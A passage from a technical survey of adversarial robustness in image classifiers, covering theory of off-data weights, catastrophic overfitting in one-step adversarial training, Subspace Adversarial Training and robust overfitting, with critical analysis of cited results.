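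For example, suppose the inputs have 1,000 dimensions, the data lie in 10 of them, and the initial weights are drawn at random with variance 1/1000. The untouched part of a unit's weight vector has 990 components, so its squared length is about 990/1000 and its length about 0.995. If an input's entries are of size 1, the input has length 31.6, and before training the unit's input $z_i$ is typically about 1 in size. A step of length 1 along the untouched part is about one thirty-second as long as the input, but it changes $z_i$ by 0.995, about as much as the whole input did before training. No training example has a component in this direction.

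### The theorem for two-layer networks

One sensitive unit doesn't make a sensitive network, because the effects of many units might cancel. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that an attacker can make them add up. Their network has $h$ hidden units and no biases,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i\, \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x),$$

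and the sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class. The output weights $a_i$ are $\pm 1/\sqrt{h}$ at random and stay fixed. Gradient descent or SGD trains only the $w_i$, which start with variance $1/n$ for $n$ input dimensions. The data lie in a linear subspace that lacks $g$ of the $n$ dimensions, but there can be any number of training examples, arranged in any way within it.

Suppose $k$ of the $h$ units are active at a point $x_0$ in the data subspace, meaning that their inputs are not negative. With high probability, the part of the slope of $f$ at $x_0$ that is orthogonal to the data subspace has length at least $\sqrt{kg/(2hn)}$. In the example above, with half the units active, this bound is 0.50, and the typical length is 0.70. A network with $f(x_0) = 3$ gives its answer a probability of about 95%. If the orthogonal part of the slope had the typical length and the slope stayed constant,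 a step of length 4.3, less than a seventh of the length of the input, would flip that answer.

The slope does not stay constant, since units switch on and off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore use a different direction from the gradient, the sum of the untouched parts of all $h$ units, each with the sign of its output weight. They show that a step along it flips the prediction, and that the step's Euclidean length need be no more than

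$$8\sqrt{2}\; f(x_0)\, \frac{h}{k'} \sqrt{\frac{n}{g}}$$

for positive $f(x_0)$, where $k'$ counts the active units that vote against the current prediction. The direction depends only on the random starting weights, so apart from its sign the same change works on every input. If $g/n$ and $k'/h$ stay fixed as $n$ grows, the bound depends only on $f(x_0)$, whereas the length of an input grows like $\sqrt{n}$. The outputs also stay modest for the examples nearest the decision boundary, because the logistic loss has almost no slope left once every output is large.

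The proof works only in very high dimensions. It needs $g \ge 32(h-1)\log(h^2 n)$, which Melamed and colleagues regard as a limitation of their technique. With $n = 1000$ and $g = 990$, this condition allows at most four hidden units. If one of the four is active and its contribution to the output has the opposite sign to the prediction, the bound is about $45 f(x_0)$, which is more than the length of the input once $f(x_0)$ exceeds 0.7.

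If the leftover random weights cause the weakness, making them smaller should reduce it. Starting with weights of standard deviation $1/(n\sqrt2)$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$ limits the off-data slope to $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.032 in the example. An adversarial change to an input with an output of 1 would then have to be about as long as the input itself. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ also shrinks the untouched part of the weights, multiplying it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.0005$, reaching the same limit would take about 76,000 steps, or 195 epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

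Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network on MNIST digits, which they projected onto 32 dimensions so that the assumption held exactly. The more they shrank the first layer's initial weights, the farther PGD had to move a digit to change its label, both for attacks orthogonal to the data and for unrestricted attacks. Shrinking the weights made almost no difference to attacks inside the 32 dimensions.

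### Fragility that survives convergence

With the logistic loss, the trained part of the weights grows without limit if training continues indefinitely, but the untouched part keeps its original size, so its share of the weights tends to zero. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, therefore argue that the untouched part cannot be the main cause of adversarial examples, though they accept that it still matters in practice because training always stops.

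Networks trained to this limit can be fragile for another reason. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky showed that, once it classifies every training example correctly, its weights approach the direction of a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_w \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_j f(x_j; w) \ge 1 \text{ for every } j.$$

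Roughly speaking, training tends toward small weights that still separate the classes by a fixed margin. In a linear classifier, such weights also put the decision boundary as far from the data as possible. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that in a two-layer ReLU network, they can instead put the boundary close to the data.

They illustrate this with 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, half in each class. Example $j$ has the value 31.6 in coordinate $j$ and 0 elsewhere. One network gives each example its own unit, with weight $2/31.6$ on the example's non-zero coordinate and a bias of $-1$. The unit's input is 1 on its own example and $-1$ on all the others, and no change shorter than 15.8 can flip a prediction. A second network halves the weights and drops the biases. Its outputs on the training examples are the same, but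 the input to every other unit is now exactly 0, so any increase activates it. Raising each of the 500 coordinates of the opposite class by 0.126 adds 0.004 to each of 500 units, 2 in total. This change has length 2.8 and takes the output from 1 to $-1$. The second network has smaller weights, so it is the better solution of the minimisation problem.

The general theorem covers $m$ training examples of length $\sqrt{n}$ that are nearly orthogonal to each other. Some two-layer network classifies them correctly, even after any change to the inputs of length up to a fixed fraction of $\sqrt{n}$. But gradient flow approaches networks for which a single change can cause errors on every training example. If both classes make up a fixed share of the data, the length of that change is of order $\sqrt{n/m}$. The change is a signed sum of the training examples, so it lies entirely inside the data subspace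 and does not involve the weights that training leaves unchanged. It also does not depend on the number of hidden units or the starting weights.

The theorem applies only to datasets with fewer examples than dimensions, and only to the training examples. In experiments on random data, Vardi and colleagues used up to $n^{1.5}$ examples. A single small perturbation still flipped the classification of every example on the margin (within 10% of the smallest output), and these made up at least 92% of the training set. They trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, which is far lower than is usual for image classifiers.

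*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions for data that form $k$ clusters with nearly orthogonal centres. Gradient flow then finds networks that classify new examples correctly, but shifting the inputs by a distance of order $\sqrt{n/k}$ along a signed sum of the centres flips nearly all of those predictions. A robust network with one unit for each cluster again exists, but the trained networks are fragile because they respond to the directions of all $k$ clusters at once, as a linear classifier would. The clusters can spread in every direction of input space, so adversarial examples can exist even when the data leave no subspace empty.

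Haldar and colleagues also study the empty dimensions, but they model the data differently. Each cluster lies on its own low-dimensional flat piece, which is shifted by a random offset into the surrounding space. They prove that as the gap between the dimension of the pieces and that of the surrounding space grows, ever smaller changes to the input can fool a fully trained two-layer network. When a change is measured by its largest coordinate, as in the usual 8/255 limit, the size required tends to zero. This would imply that enlarging images without adding detail makes a classifier easier to attack. In this model, though, the offset identifies an example's cluster. The weights orthogonal to the flat pieces are combinations of the offsets and noise, so the network has learned them from the data.

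### Inserting constant pixels

Researchers can also add empty dimensions to images deliberately. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) spread the pixels of CIFAR-10 images over a larger grid and filled the gaps with a constant. In their main run, the constant was zero and the real pixels were five apart, so each image grew from 32 by 32 pixels to 160 by 160, and 24 of every 25 pixels were inserted. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images without adversarial training and let the attacker change every pixel, real or inserted, by up to 8/255. They then measured accuracy on the attacked images, both before and after resetting the inserted pixels to zero.

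| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Unmodified | PGD, 20 steps | BIM, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 90.47% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| With inserted pixels | 95.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| With inserted pixels, reset after the attack | 95.63% | 88.11% | 60.02% | 86.25% |

The rise from 0% to 88.11% shows that PGD did nearly all its damage through the inserted pixels. Its changes to the real pixels were seldom enough to change the prediction. This is partly because the attacker had 24 inserted pixels to change for every real one.

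The reset is not a defence, and Bai and colleagues don't claim that it is. Their attacker did not account for the reset. One who knew about it would leave the inserted pixels alone and change only the real ones. Even without that knowledge, BIM, a simpler relative of PGD with half as many steps, lowered the accuracy after the reset to 60.02%, so 88.11% is not a measure of the network's robustness. Bai and colleagues also say that the higher accuracy on unmodified pictures comes with lower robustness, but the ordinary network's accuracy under attack was already only 0.07%.

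The main run did not involve untouched weights either. A convolutional layer slides one small filter over the whole picture. Here the filter covered 7 by 7 pixels and moved two pixels at a time. Because the real pixels were five apart, each weight in the filter was multiplied by real pixels at some positions and by inserted ones at others, and training adjusted all the filter's weights. The attacker exploited these trained weights at positions where they would normally be multiplied by zero.

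Bai and colleagues also tried four combinations that come closer to the theory, in which the filter's step is a multiple of the spacing between real pixels. When both are two pixels, for example, some of the filter's weights are only ever multiplied by inserted zeros, so they receive no gradient. After the reset, accuracy under PGD was at most 0.07%. The changes to the real pixels were enough to fool these networks, so the untouched weights were not needed for the attack to succeed.

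Weight decay probably made those weights useless to the attacker. With the learning rates, momentum and decay that Bai and colleagues used, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value over the 200 epochs. They instead suggest that, with the regular alignment, the network learns less sharply that the inserted pixels are constant. Training the same networks without weight decay would help decide between these explanations, since the inserted pixels should then become more useful to the attacker if decay is responsible.

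### Real images

The derivation holds only approximately for photographs, because they do not lie in a small linear subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 principal components account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%. The remaining 5% is spread over more than 2,800 directions.

*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) analyzes the case where the data have a small variance $\sigma^2$ in the directions orthogonal to the subspace. In linear regression with learning rate $\eta$, each step moves the weight along such a direction only a fraction $\eta\sigma^2$ of the way to its best value for the training data. A direction with a ten-thousandth of the variance therefore takes ten thousand times as many steps, so a normal training run leaves the weight along it almost unchanged.

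Longer training doesn't reliably fix this, because the value that best fits the training data can itself be large. With $N$ examples, it is of order $1/(\sigma\sqrt{N})$, because the regression fits accidental correlations between the noise and the labels. Keeping it bounded takes a number of examples proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, and ReLU networks in He and colleagues' experiments needed far more than that.

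The curvature of the data is a more serious difficulty. Haldar and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of between 9 and 32, depending on the method, out of 3,072 dimensions. These figures measure how many ways a picture can vary locally, but the derivation depends on the linear span of the whole dataset, which can be much larger. For example, the dot's two coordinates are enough to describe any picture of one white dot on a black background, but together these pictures span every pixel direction, so training leaves no direction in the first-layer weights unchanged. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case as an open problem.

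Most image classifiers also have a convolutional first layer, whose gradient is a combination of small image patches rather than whole images. In a typical CIFAR-10 network, the patches are 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so each filter has 27 weights, and patches from photographs almost certainly vary in all 27 directions. In the ordinary network in the table above, weight decay would have shrunk any component of the weights that the gradients didn't change to almost nothing, and PGD still reduced the network's accuracy to 0.07%.

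Weights that training leaves unchanged are a proven source of adversarial examples in simple networks, but there must be other sources. Smaller starting weights made the MNIST networks harder to attack outside the data subspace, but attacks inside it still worked. The theorems of Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues also do not require the data to leave any directions empty.

Adversarial training changes the derivation because the network trains on $x_j + \delta_j$ instead of $x_j$. The attack chooses $\delta_j$ by following the slope of the loss with respect to the input, and this slope includes the leftover random weights. The attacked examples therefore leave the data subspace, $q \cdot (x_j + \delta_j)$ is no longer zero, and the gradient changes the weights that ordinary training could not.

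## Catastrophic overfitting and adversarial training inside a subspace

Adversarial training can change weights that ordinary training leaves unchanged, but it takes more computation. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient calculations per batch before each weight update, whereas FGSM needs one. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter made one-step training competitive by starting each attack at a random point within the perturbation limit. Li and colleagues use this method, usually called Fast AT, as the baseline in *Subspace Adversarial Training*. They note that the random start helps only when the attack's step is fairly short. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, steps longer than 12/255 still lead to catastrophic overfitting.

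Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse almost batch by batch in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, without the random start. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and the steep part of the fall took 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, it dropped from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80% and accuracy under FGSM also rose. Accuracy under three-step PGD climbed to 86%, so a short iterative attack is not a safe way to check for the collapse.

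Of the images that the network classified robustly at first, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image did. These early failures tended to have the smallest gaps between the logit of the correct class and that of the runner-up. In a second, independently trained run, images failed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48).

### A loss that bends along the attack

FGSM works well only if the slope of the loss stays roughly the same all the way to the limit. Take one picture and let $t$ be the distance moved along the FGSM direction, with $t = 1$ at the limit. Suppose the loss along the way is

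$$\ell(t) = 0.5 + 4t - ct^2.$$

If $c = 0$, the loss rises in a straight line to 4.5 at the end, and FGSM has found the worst point. If $c = 4$, the loss rises to 1.5 halfway and is back at 0.5 by the end. In a problem with two classes, the network then gives the right class a probability of 61% at both ends and 22% in the middle, so FGSM fails but an attack that stops halfway succeeds. One-step training reduces only $\ell(1)$, which it can do by reducing the initial slope, making the network more robust, or by increasing $c$, which doesn't make it more robust.

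Several explanations of catastrophic overfitting measure different aspects of this bend. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, track the linearity error

$$\left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)\right|,$$

which equals $c$ in the example. In their FGSM run it jumped at the moment robust accuracy collapsed, whereas with TRADES, a multi-step training method, it stayed close to zero throughout.

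Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compare slopes instead. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\lambda\left(1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x \ell(x),\ \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\right)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a random change within the limit and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. In the example with $c = 4$, the slope is 4 at the start and $-4$ at the end, so the gradients there point in opposite directions.

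Kim, Lee and Lee found that, after the collapse, a picture could be classified correctly at both ends of the FGSM step and wrongly in between, which they call a distorted decision boundary. Their remedy is to check a few intermediate points and train on a shorter step if that shorter step already changes the prediction. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* studies "abnormal" adversarial examples, training pictures whose loss falls when the attack is supposed to raise it. In the example, this happens once $c$ exceeds 4. With $c = 4.3$, the loss ends at 0.2, below where it started. A few abnormal examples existed before the collapse, and their number changed sharply when it began. Training that hindered abnormal examples also prevented the collapse.

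That the bend and the collapse arrive together is no surprise. If the loss were exactly linear within the limit, FGSM would be the worst-case attack, and a network could not withstand FGSM while failing against PGD. A collapsed network must therefore have a loss that is far from linear, whatever started the process. (Li and Yu also offer a derivation, but one of its steps replaces the change in loss by its linear approximation, which assumes away the error they want to bound.)

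Interventions are better evidence, but their results are mixed. With a cyclic learning rate, which rises and then falls once over a short run, GradAlign ended at 46.73% accuracy under PGD-50, an attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts. When Li and colleagues trained with it for 200 epochs and lowered the learning rate in steps, accuracy peaked at 42.16% and ended at 0.02%. At the larger perturbation limit of 16/255, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs reported in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In Li and colleagues' 200-epoch runs, the method of Kim and colleagues ended at 32.43% on CIFAR-10 but 0.91% on CIFAR-100. Li and Yu penalise the linearity error directly and report 49.6% under PGD-50 and 44.3% under AutoAttack after 30 epochs. Keeping the loss close to linear therefore delays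 or prevents the collapse in many settings, but this doesn't explain why training so often makes the loss nonlinear.

### What the network learns from the perturbation

FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A network that learned to use this information would classify the perturbed training images correctly without becoming robust. Zhao and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, where someone plants a pattern in the training data and the network learns to associate the pattern with a class.

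Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with random starts and perturbations of up to 16/255. Training collapsed, and the network correctly classified 80.80% of unmodified images and 76.62% of FGSM images, but none under ten-step PGD. They then added a loss term that discourages the attack direction for an image from resembling the average direction for its class. Training no longer collapsed, and the final network reached 33.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 14.76% under AutoAttack. They conclude that the perturbations had contained a trigger for each class.

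Zhao and colleagues also found that the attack directions for different classes were clearly distinct early in training but overlapped almost completely after the collapse. This fits the trigger explanation poorly, because a strong trigger for each class should have kept the directions apart. They answer that the trigger is weak and makes up only a small part of the perturbation. The added term may also have stabilised training for some other reason, since penalties on quite different quantities stabilise it too.

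Their evidence from the weights is more relevant here. Collapsed networks had outlier weights, much larger than the average size in their layer. Penalising only the outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs at 16/255, with a final AutoAttack accuracy of 15.70%. Penalising the squares of all the weights did not prevent it, and clipping the outliers helped only partly. Outliers may be the usual way training reaches collapse, but they can't be the collapse itself, since rescaling a ReLU unit can create them without changing what the network computes.

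A collapsed network can also recover. Zhao and colleagues trained one for one epoch on unmodified images, then resumed one-step adversarial training. All three runs stayed stable afterwards if that epoch updated all the weights, but all three collapsed again if it updated only the first layers. They warn that the collapse tends to return after this kind of repair.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after catastrophic overfitting, the network had stopped using almost all of the features that are common to several classes. The same features fade during robust overfitting. This finding does not explain why the network loses them within only a few dozen batches in one-step training.

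### Gradients that cancel

Li and colleagues look for the cause in the gradients with respect to the weights. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on the $i$-th attacked picture in a batch of $n$, two different quantities are of interest:

$$\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\right\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|g_i\|.$$

The first is the length of the batch gradient, which determines how far the weights move. The second is the average length of the gradients of individual pictures. If two pictures have the gradients $(5, 0)$ and $(-5, 0)$, the first quantity is 0 and the second is 5. The weights don't move because the two gradients cancel.

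In the collapsing Fast AT run described earlier, Li and colleagues measured the average gradient length on one fixed batch of 256 pictures. It was nearly constant until epoch 64, then rose sharply just as the robustness vanished. They think the pictures' gradients had been balancing each other until the network began to fit the perturbation of each training picture separately. When they repeated the run but cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 shortly before epoch 64, the gradients grew more slowly and the collapse still happened, but much later.

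The balance is partly an inference, because Li and colleagues deduce that the batch gradient was small from the levelling off of training accuracy. But SGD can also level off while the gradient is large, as in Song and colleagues' valley. The gradients also grew at the same moment as robustness vanished, so their growth could as easily be a result of that loss of robustness as its cause.

Pan's finer measurements do show the order of events for one other quantity, the cosine between the directions of the one-step attack and a PGD attack on the same pictures. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD collapsed only afterwards. The loss therefore began to bend over inputs before the collapse, and a check once per epoch would have missed this.

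### A nearly level path to the collapsed weights

One-step training reduces $L_{\text{FGSM}}(w)$, the average loss on images attacked by FGSM at the weights $w$. This loss is never higher than the robust loss, and the two are close as long as FGSM finds nearly the worst perturbation. Catastrophic overfitting happens when the weights reach a region where the FGSM loss is still low but the robust loss is very high.

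To map the way there, Pan kept a running average $\bar w$ alongside the current weights $w$. After each batch, the average moves 0.05% of the way toward the current weights. At 12 times around the collapse, he evaluated the networks on the straight line

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha(w - \bar w),$$

repeating the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69 to 77% of its value, with the sharp drop beginning 60 to 80% of the way along. There was no barrier in the training loss between the robust network and the collapsed one.

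Pan concludes that the training loss exerts almost no force along this direction, so nothing pulls the weights back once they have drifted. The measurements support the lack of a strong restoring force, but they are less convincing evidence that the loss did not push the weights in this direction in the first place.

The 7.5% may be a meaningful change. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which sets the target probability to 0.64 for the right class and 0.04 for each of the other nine. The lowest possible loss is then 1.44, and uniform guessing gives 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, 7.5% of it is between 0.11 and 0.17, which is an eighth to a fifth of the difference between uniform guessing and a perfect fit.

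The lines also start from an averaged network, and averaged weights often have a lower loss than the weights at any single step. The loss could therefore have fallen along the path that training took and still look level on a line from the average. Finally, pure noise would be unlikely to bring three separate runs to the same cliff within two epochs of each other. Pan himself accepts that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent bias.

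### Training in 80 directions

If training collapses because the weights move into a bad region of weight space, one remedy is to block the directions that lead there. Subspace Adversarial Training (Sub-AT) restricts adversarial training to directions the weights followed while the network was still robust. For one-step training on CIFAR-10, it works as follows.

1. Train a network with Fast AT at a learning rate of 0.1. Save the initial weights $w_0$, then save the weights twice per epoch for 65 epochs, which gives 131 checkpoints.
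2. Apply DLDR, the principal component analysis of checkpoints described earlier, and keep the 80 directions along which the checkpoints vary most. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $P$.
3. Rewind the network to $w_0$, discarding everything it had learned except the directions.
4. For each batch, attack the pictures as usual and calculate the full gradient $g$ of the loss over the weights. Then update the weights by

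$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha P P^\top g.$$

As in the earlier four-weight example, each step keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the chosen directions, so training adjusts just 80 numbers. Li and colleagues use a constant learning rate of $\alpha = 1$ for 40 epochs. The attacker is not restricted at all. (You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, place the subspace in the latent space, among the network's internal signals, but it is a subspace of the weights.)

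The checkpoints have to come from before the collapse, and finding out when it happens requires testing the network against a multi-step attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, Fast AT collapsed in epoch 17, and Li and colleagues sampled 16 epochs. On CIFAR-10 they sampled 65 epochs, although the run they plot collapsed in epoch 64. The timing varies a little between runs, and one or two bad epochs would affect only a few of the 131 checkpoints. The best robust accuracy varied by less than one point when they used between 50 and 100 directions.

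All results below are for a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images, and "final" is the average of the last five epochs (or the last epoch alone for the cyclic schedule).

| CIFAR-10 training | Attack | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, all weights | PGD-50 | 39.95% | 0.00% |
| One-step, all weights, cyclic learning rate | PGD-50 | 45.82% | 45.69% |
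| One-step, 80 directions | PGD-50 | 48.22% | 47.88% |
| Ten-step, all weights | PGD-20 | 51.09% | 42.92% |
| Ten-step, 120 directions | PGD-20 | 52.79% | 52.31% |

Training in the subspace prevented the sudden collapse in one-step training and nearly all of the gradual decline in ten-step training. For ten-step training, Li and colleagues took the subspace's directions from the first 100 epochs, before the first cut in the learning rate. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where the robust accuracy of ten-step training fell from 26.80% to 19.38% when all weights were trained, but only from 27.50% to 27.02% in the subspace.

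One-step training in the subspace also avoided collapse under attacks that usually cause it. Li and colleagues raised the attack's step to 16/255 without a collapse, then raised the perturbation limit used in training too. A network trained at 16/255 and tested at 8/255 reached 51.46% accuracy under PGD-50. This result is the basis for the paper's main claim that pure one-step training can exceed 51% and compete with ten-step training, while taking 1.0 hour instead of 7.0.

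AutoAttack gives a less favourable comparison.

| CIFAR-10, tested at 8/255, best checkpoint | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| One-step at 8/255, 80 directions | 48.22% | 44.20% |
| One-step at 16/255, 80 directions | 51.46% | 46.11% |
| Ten-step, all weights | 50.79% | 47.29% |
| Ten-step, 120 directions | 52.48% | 48.37% |
| One-step at 16/255, directions from the ten-step run | 54.17% | 49.14% |

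The headline network loses 5.35 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD-50, while the ordinary ten-step network loses only 3.50, so the headline network goes from 0.67 points ahead to 1.18 points behind. It still beats Fast AT, whose best checkpoint reached only 37.55% under AutoAttack. It also still avoids a collapse, with 46.03% at the end of training.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where training with a weak one-step attack gave the most robust network in the table, provided that the 120 directions came from a ten-step run. Much of what the network needed for robustness must already have been in the directions. But the comparison with the row above also changes the training limit from 8/255 to 16/255, so the attack and the limit both contribute to the difference.

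Sub-AT did much worse in an outside test by Li and Yu, who trained several methods for 30 epochs each. It reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD-50 and 38.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 45.1% and 41.5% for Fast AT and 46.8% and 44.1% for GradAlign. This is not quite a failed replication, because the original run lasted 65 epochs and so gave Sub-AT a much longer training path from which to extract directions. The result does suggest that the benefit depends on having enough good checkpoints.

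### What else could explain the result

Li and colleagues argue that the subspace works because it controls the growth of the gradients. The average gradient length did stay low throughout Sub-AT, but the projection shortens the weight update without limiting the gradient itself. If the collapsed networks lie outside the subspace, training inside it cannot reach them, and the large gradients that accompany a collapse never appear. The average gradient length would stay low whether large gradients cause the collapse or result from it.

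A direct test would be to train all the weights but shorten any single image's gradient that grows longer than was usual before the collapse. If growing gradients cause the collapse, this should prevent it without restricting training to a subspace. If the network still collapses, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

The two runs also differ in their learning rates. The one-step network whose accuracy fell to zero trained for 200 epochs on a schedule with two sudden cuts, while Sub-AT used a constant rate for 40 epochs. Switching the ordinary network to the cyclic schedule prevented the collapse and raised its best accuracy from 39.95% to 45.82%, which is 5.9 of the 8.3 points that Sub-AT gained. On CIFAR-100, however, Fast AT still ended at 0.00% with the cyclic schedule, whereas Sub-AT ended at 24.55%. Sub-AT also gave similar results over a wide range of constant learning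 rates. The schedule can therefore account for most of the gain on CIFAR-10, but not for Sub-AT's stability in general.

Early stopping explains only part of the method's gain. The method does benefit from it, because the directions come from before the collapse. But as Li and colleagues point out, the best single checkpoint of the original run had a robust accuracy of 39.95%, and no stopping rule could have done better on that run.

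Averaging the checkpoints is a more serious alternative. Because $w_0$ is one of the checkpoints, the displacement from $w_0$ to their mean $\bar w$ is one of the centred checkpoints with its sign reversed. With all 130 directions that the checkpoints can span, subspace training could reach $\bar w$ and every other weighted average of the checkpoints exactly. In the earlier example with four weights, training started at $(0,0,0,0)$ and the mean was $(1,2,1,2)$, which equals $3u_1 - u_2$. Keeping only 80 directions loses very little, because the first 80 components would hold over 99% of the variance even if the checkpoints came from a pure random walk.

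Sub-AT may therefore amount to using gradient descent to find a good weighted average of robust networks, which can be much better than any one of them. All the CIFAR-10 checkpoints come from training at a high learning rate, where noise keeps the weights away from the bottom of the loss valley, and averaging cancels much of that noise. In the benchmark that Pan uses, weight averaging alone raised the accuracy of multi-step adversarial training under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49%.

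One control is to average the same 131 checkpoints, recalculate the normalisation statistics for the averaged weights, and attack the resulting network with PGD-50. If its accuracy were close to 48%, the 40 epochs of training in the subspace would have contributed almost nothing. If it were much lower, averaging could not be the whole explanation.

Another control would test whether the small number of directions matters, or only that they come from before the collapse. One could extract 80 directions from checkpoints on both sides of the collapse and repeat the training. If the network then collapsed, the protection would come from the choice of checkpoints. It would also take little compute to measure how much of the change in the weights across the collapse lies in the original 80 directions. If almost none does, the subspace works by excluding that change. Random directions, the usual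 comparison for a subspace method, would be of little use here, because a network can barely learn CIFAR-10 in 80 of them.

Li and colleagues report none of these controls. Pan's experiments come closest, though he ran them on a different training method. It is a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on unmodified and attacked pictures, and without further help it collapsed in two of four runs. Pan then added a rule that resets all the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out pictures drops more than 8 points below its best. With the rule, four runs finished without a lasting collapse and averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. (Pan notes that four successes are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.)

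The recovery came from the weight average itself. In one run, Pan ignored the accuracy signal and reset the weights once, at epoch 18, and the run ended at 49.99%. When he used a higher threshold, the reset came one epoch too late. The average already contained too many collapsed weights, and the run ended at 7.94%. Changing the loss instead of resetting the weights also failed, ending at 7.05%. For this training method, then, resetting to an average from before the collapse is enough, without restricting the directions of training.

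The result doesn't carry over to every one-step method. With plain FGSM training, the same rule gave only 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, and without a cap on resets it triggered 68 of them in 100 epochs. The running average still had 44 to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD after the collapse, but it too drifted as training continued. Sub-AT keeps its directions fixed, so it might still help where a moving average fails. A comparison on plain FGSM training would test that.

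Pan also restored the earlier values of only the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most during the collapse. Accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 4.3% to 13.3%, far below the original 40.9%. The damage is therefore spread over many layers. This is consistent with the idea of a few harmful directions, because a single direction in weight space can involve every weight in the network.

### Robustness early in ordinary training

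Sub-AT and Pan's resets both depend on the network having been more robust earlier in its training. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about ordinary training on unmodified images in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*. They measured robustness to natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and contrast changes, but did not test adversarial attacks.

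Yang and colleagues compared a ResNet-18's internal signals for a picture and a corrupted copy of it. In the first layers, the two sets of signals were most alike early in training and gradually diverged. The deeper layers showed no such trend. They therefore tried to preserve the early state of the first layers. For a ResNet-50, freezing these layers early in training raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, from 39.2% to 42.5%. Letting them train, resetting them to an earlier state and then continuing at a much lower learning rate gave 43.1%.

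One of their own checks counts against the idea that the first layers learn something robust and then lose it. With a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes, they tried freezing the first layers at different epochs from 0 to 40. Freezing at epoch 0 worked at least as well as freezing later, even though the layers still had their random starting weights and so had no learned robustness to preserve. The benefit more likely comes from preventing the first layers from adapting too closely to uncorrupted images.

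Applying these results to adversarial attacks requires a separate test. The evidence that adversarial robustness peaks early comes from adversarial training.

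## Flatness of the robust loss and robust overfitting

Multi-step adversarial training avoids sudden collapse, but the network is usually less robust at the end of training than it was partway through. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) called this "robust overfitting" and found it on four datasets. The table shows accuracy under PGD at the best checkpoint and averaged over the last five epochs.

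| Dataset | Limit | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

When a published robust ImageNet network was trained further, its accuracy swung widely over the last epochs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave a smoother decline and a lower peak. Wider networks reached higher peaks, but their final accuracy was still well below the peak.

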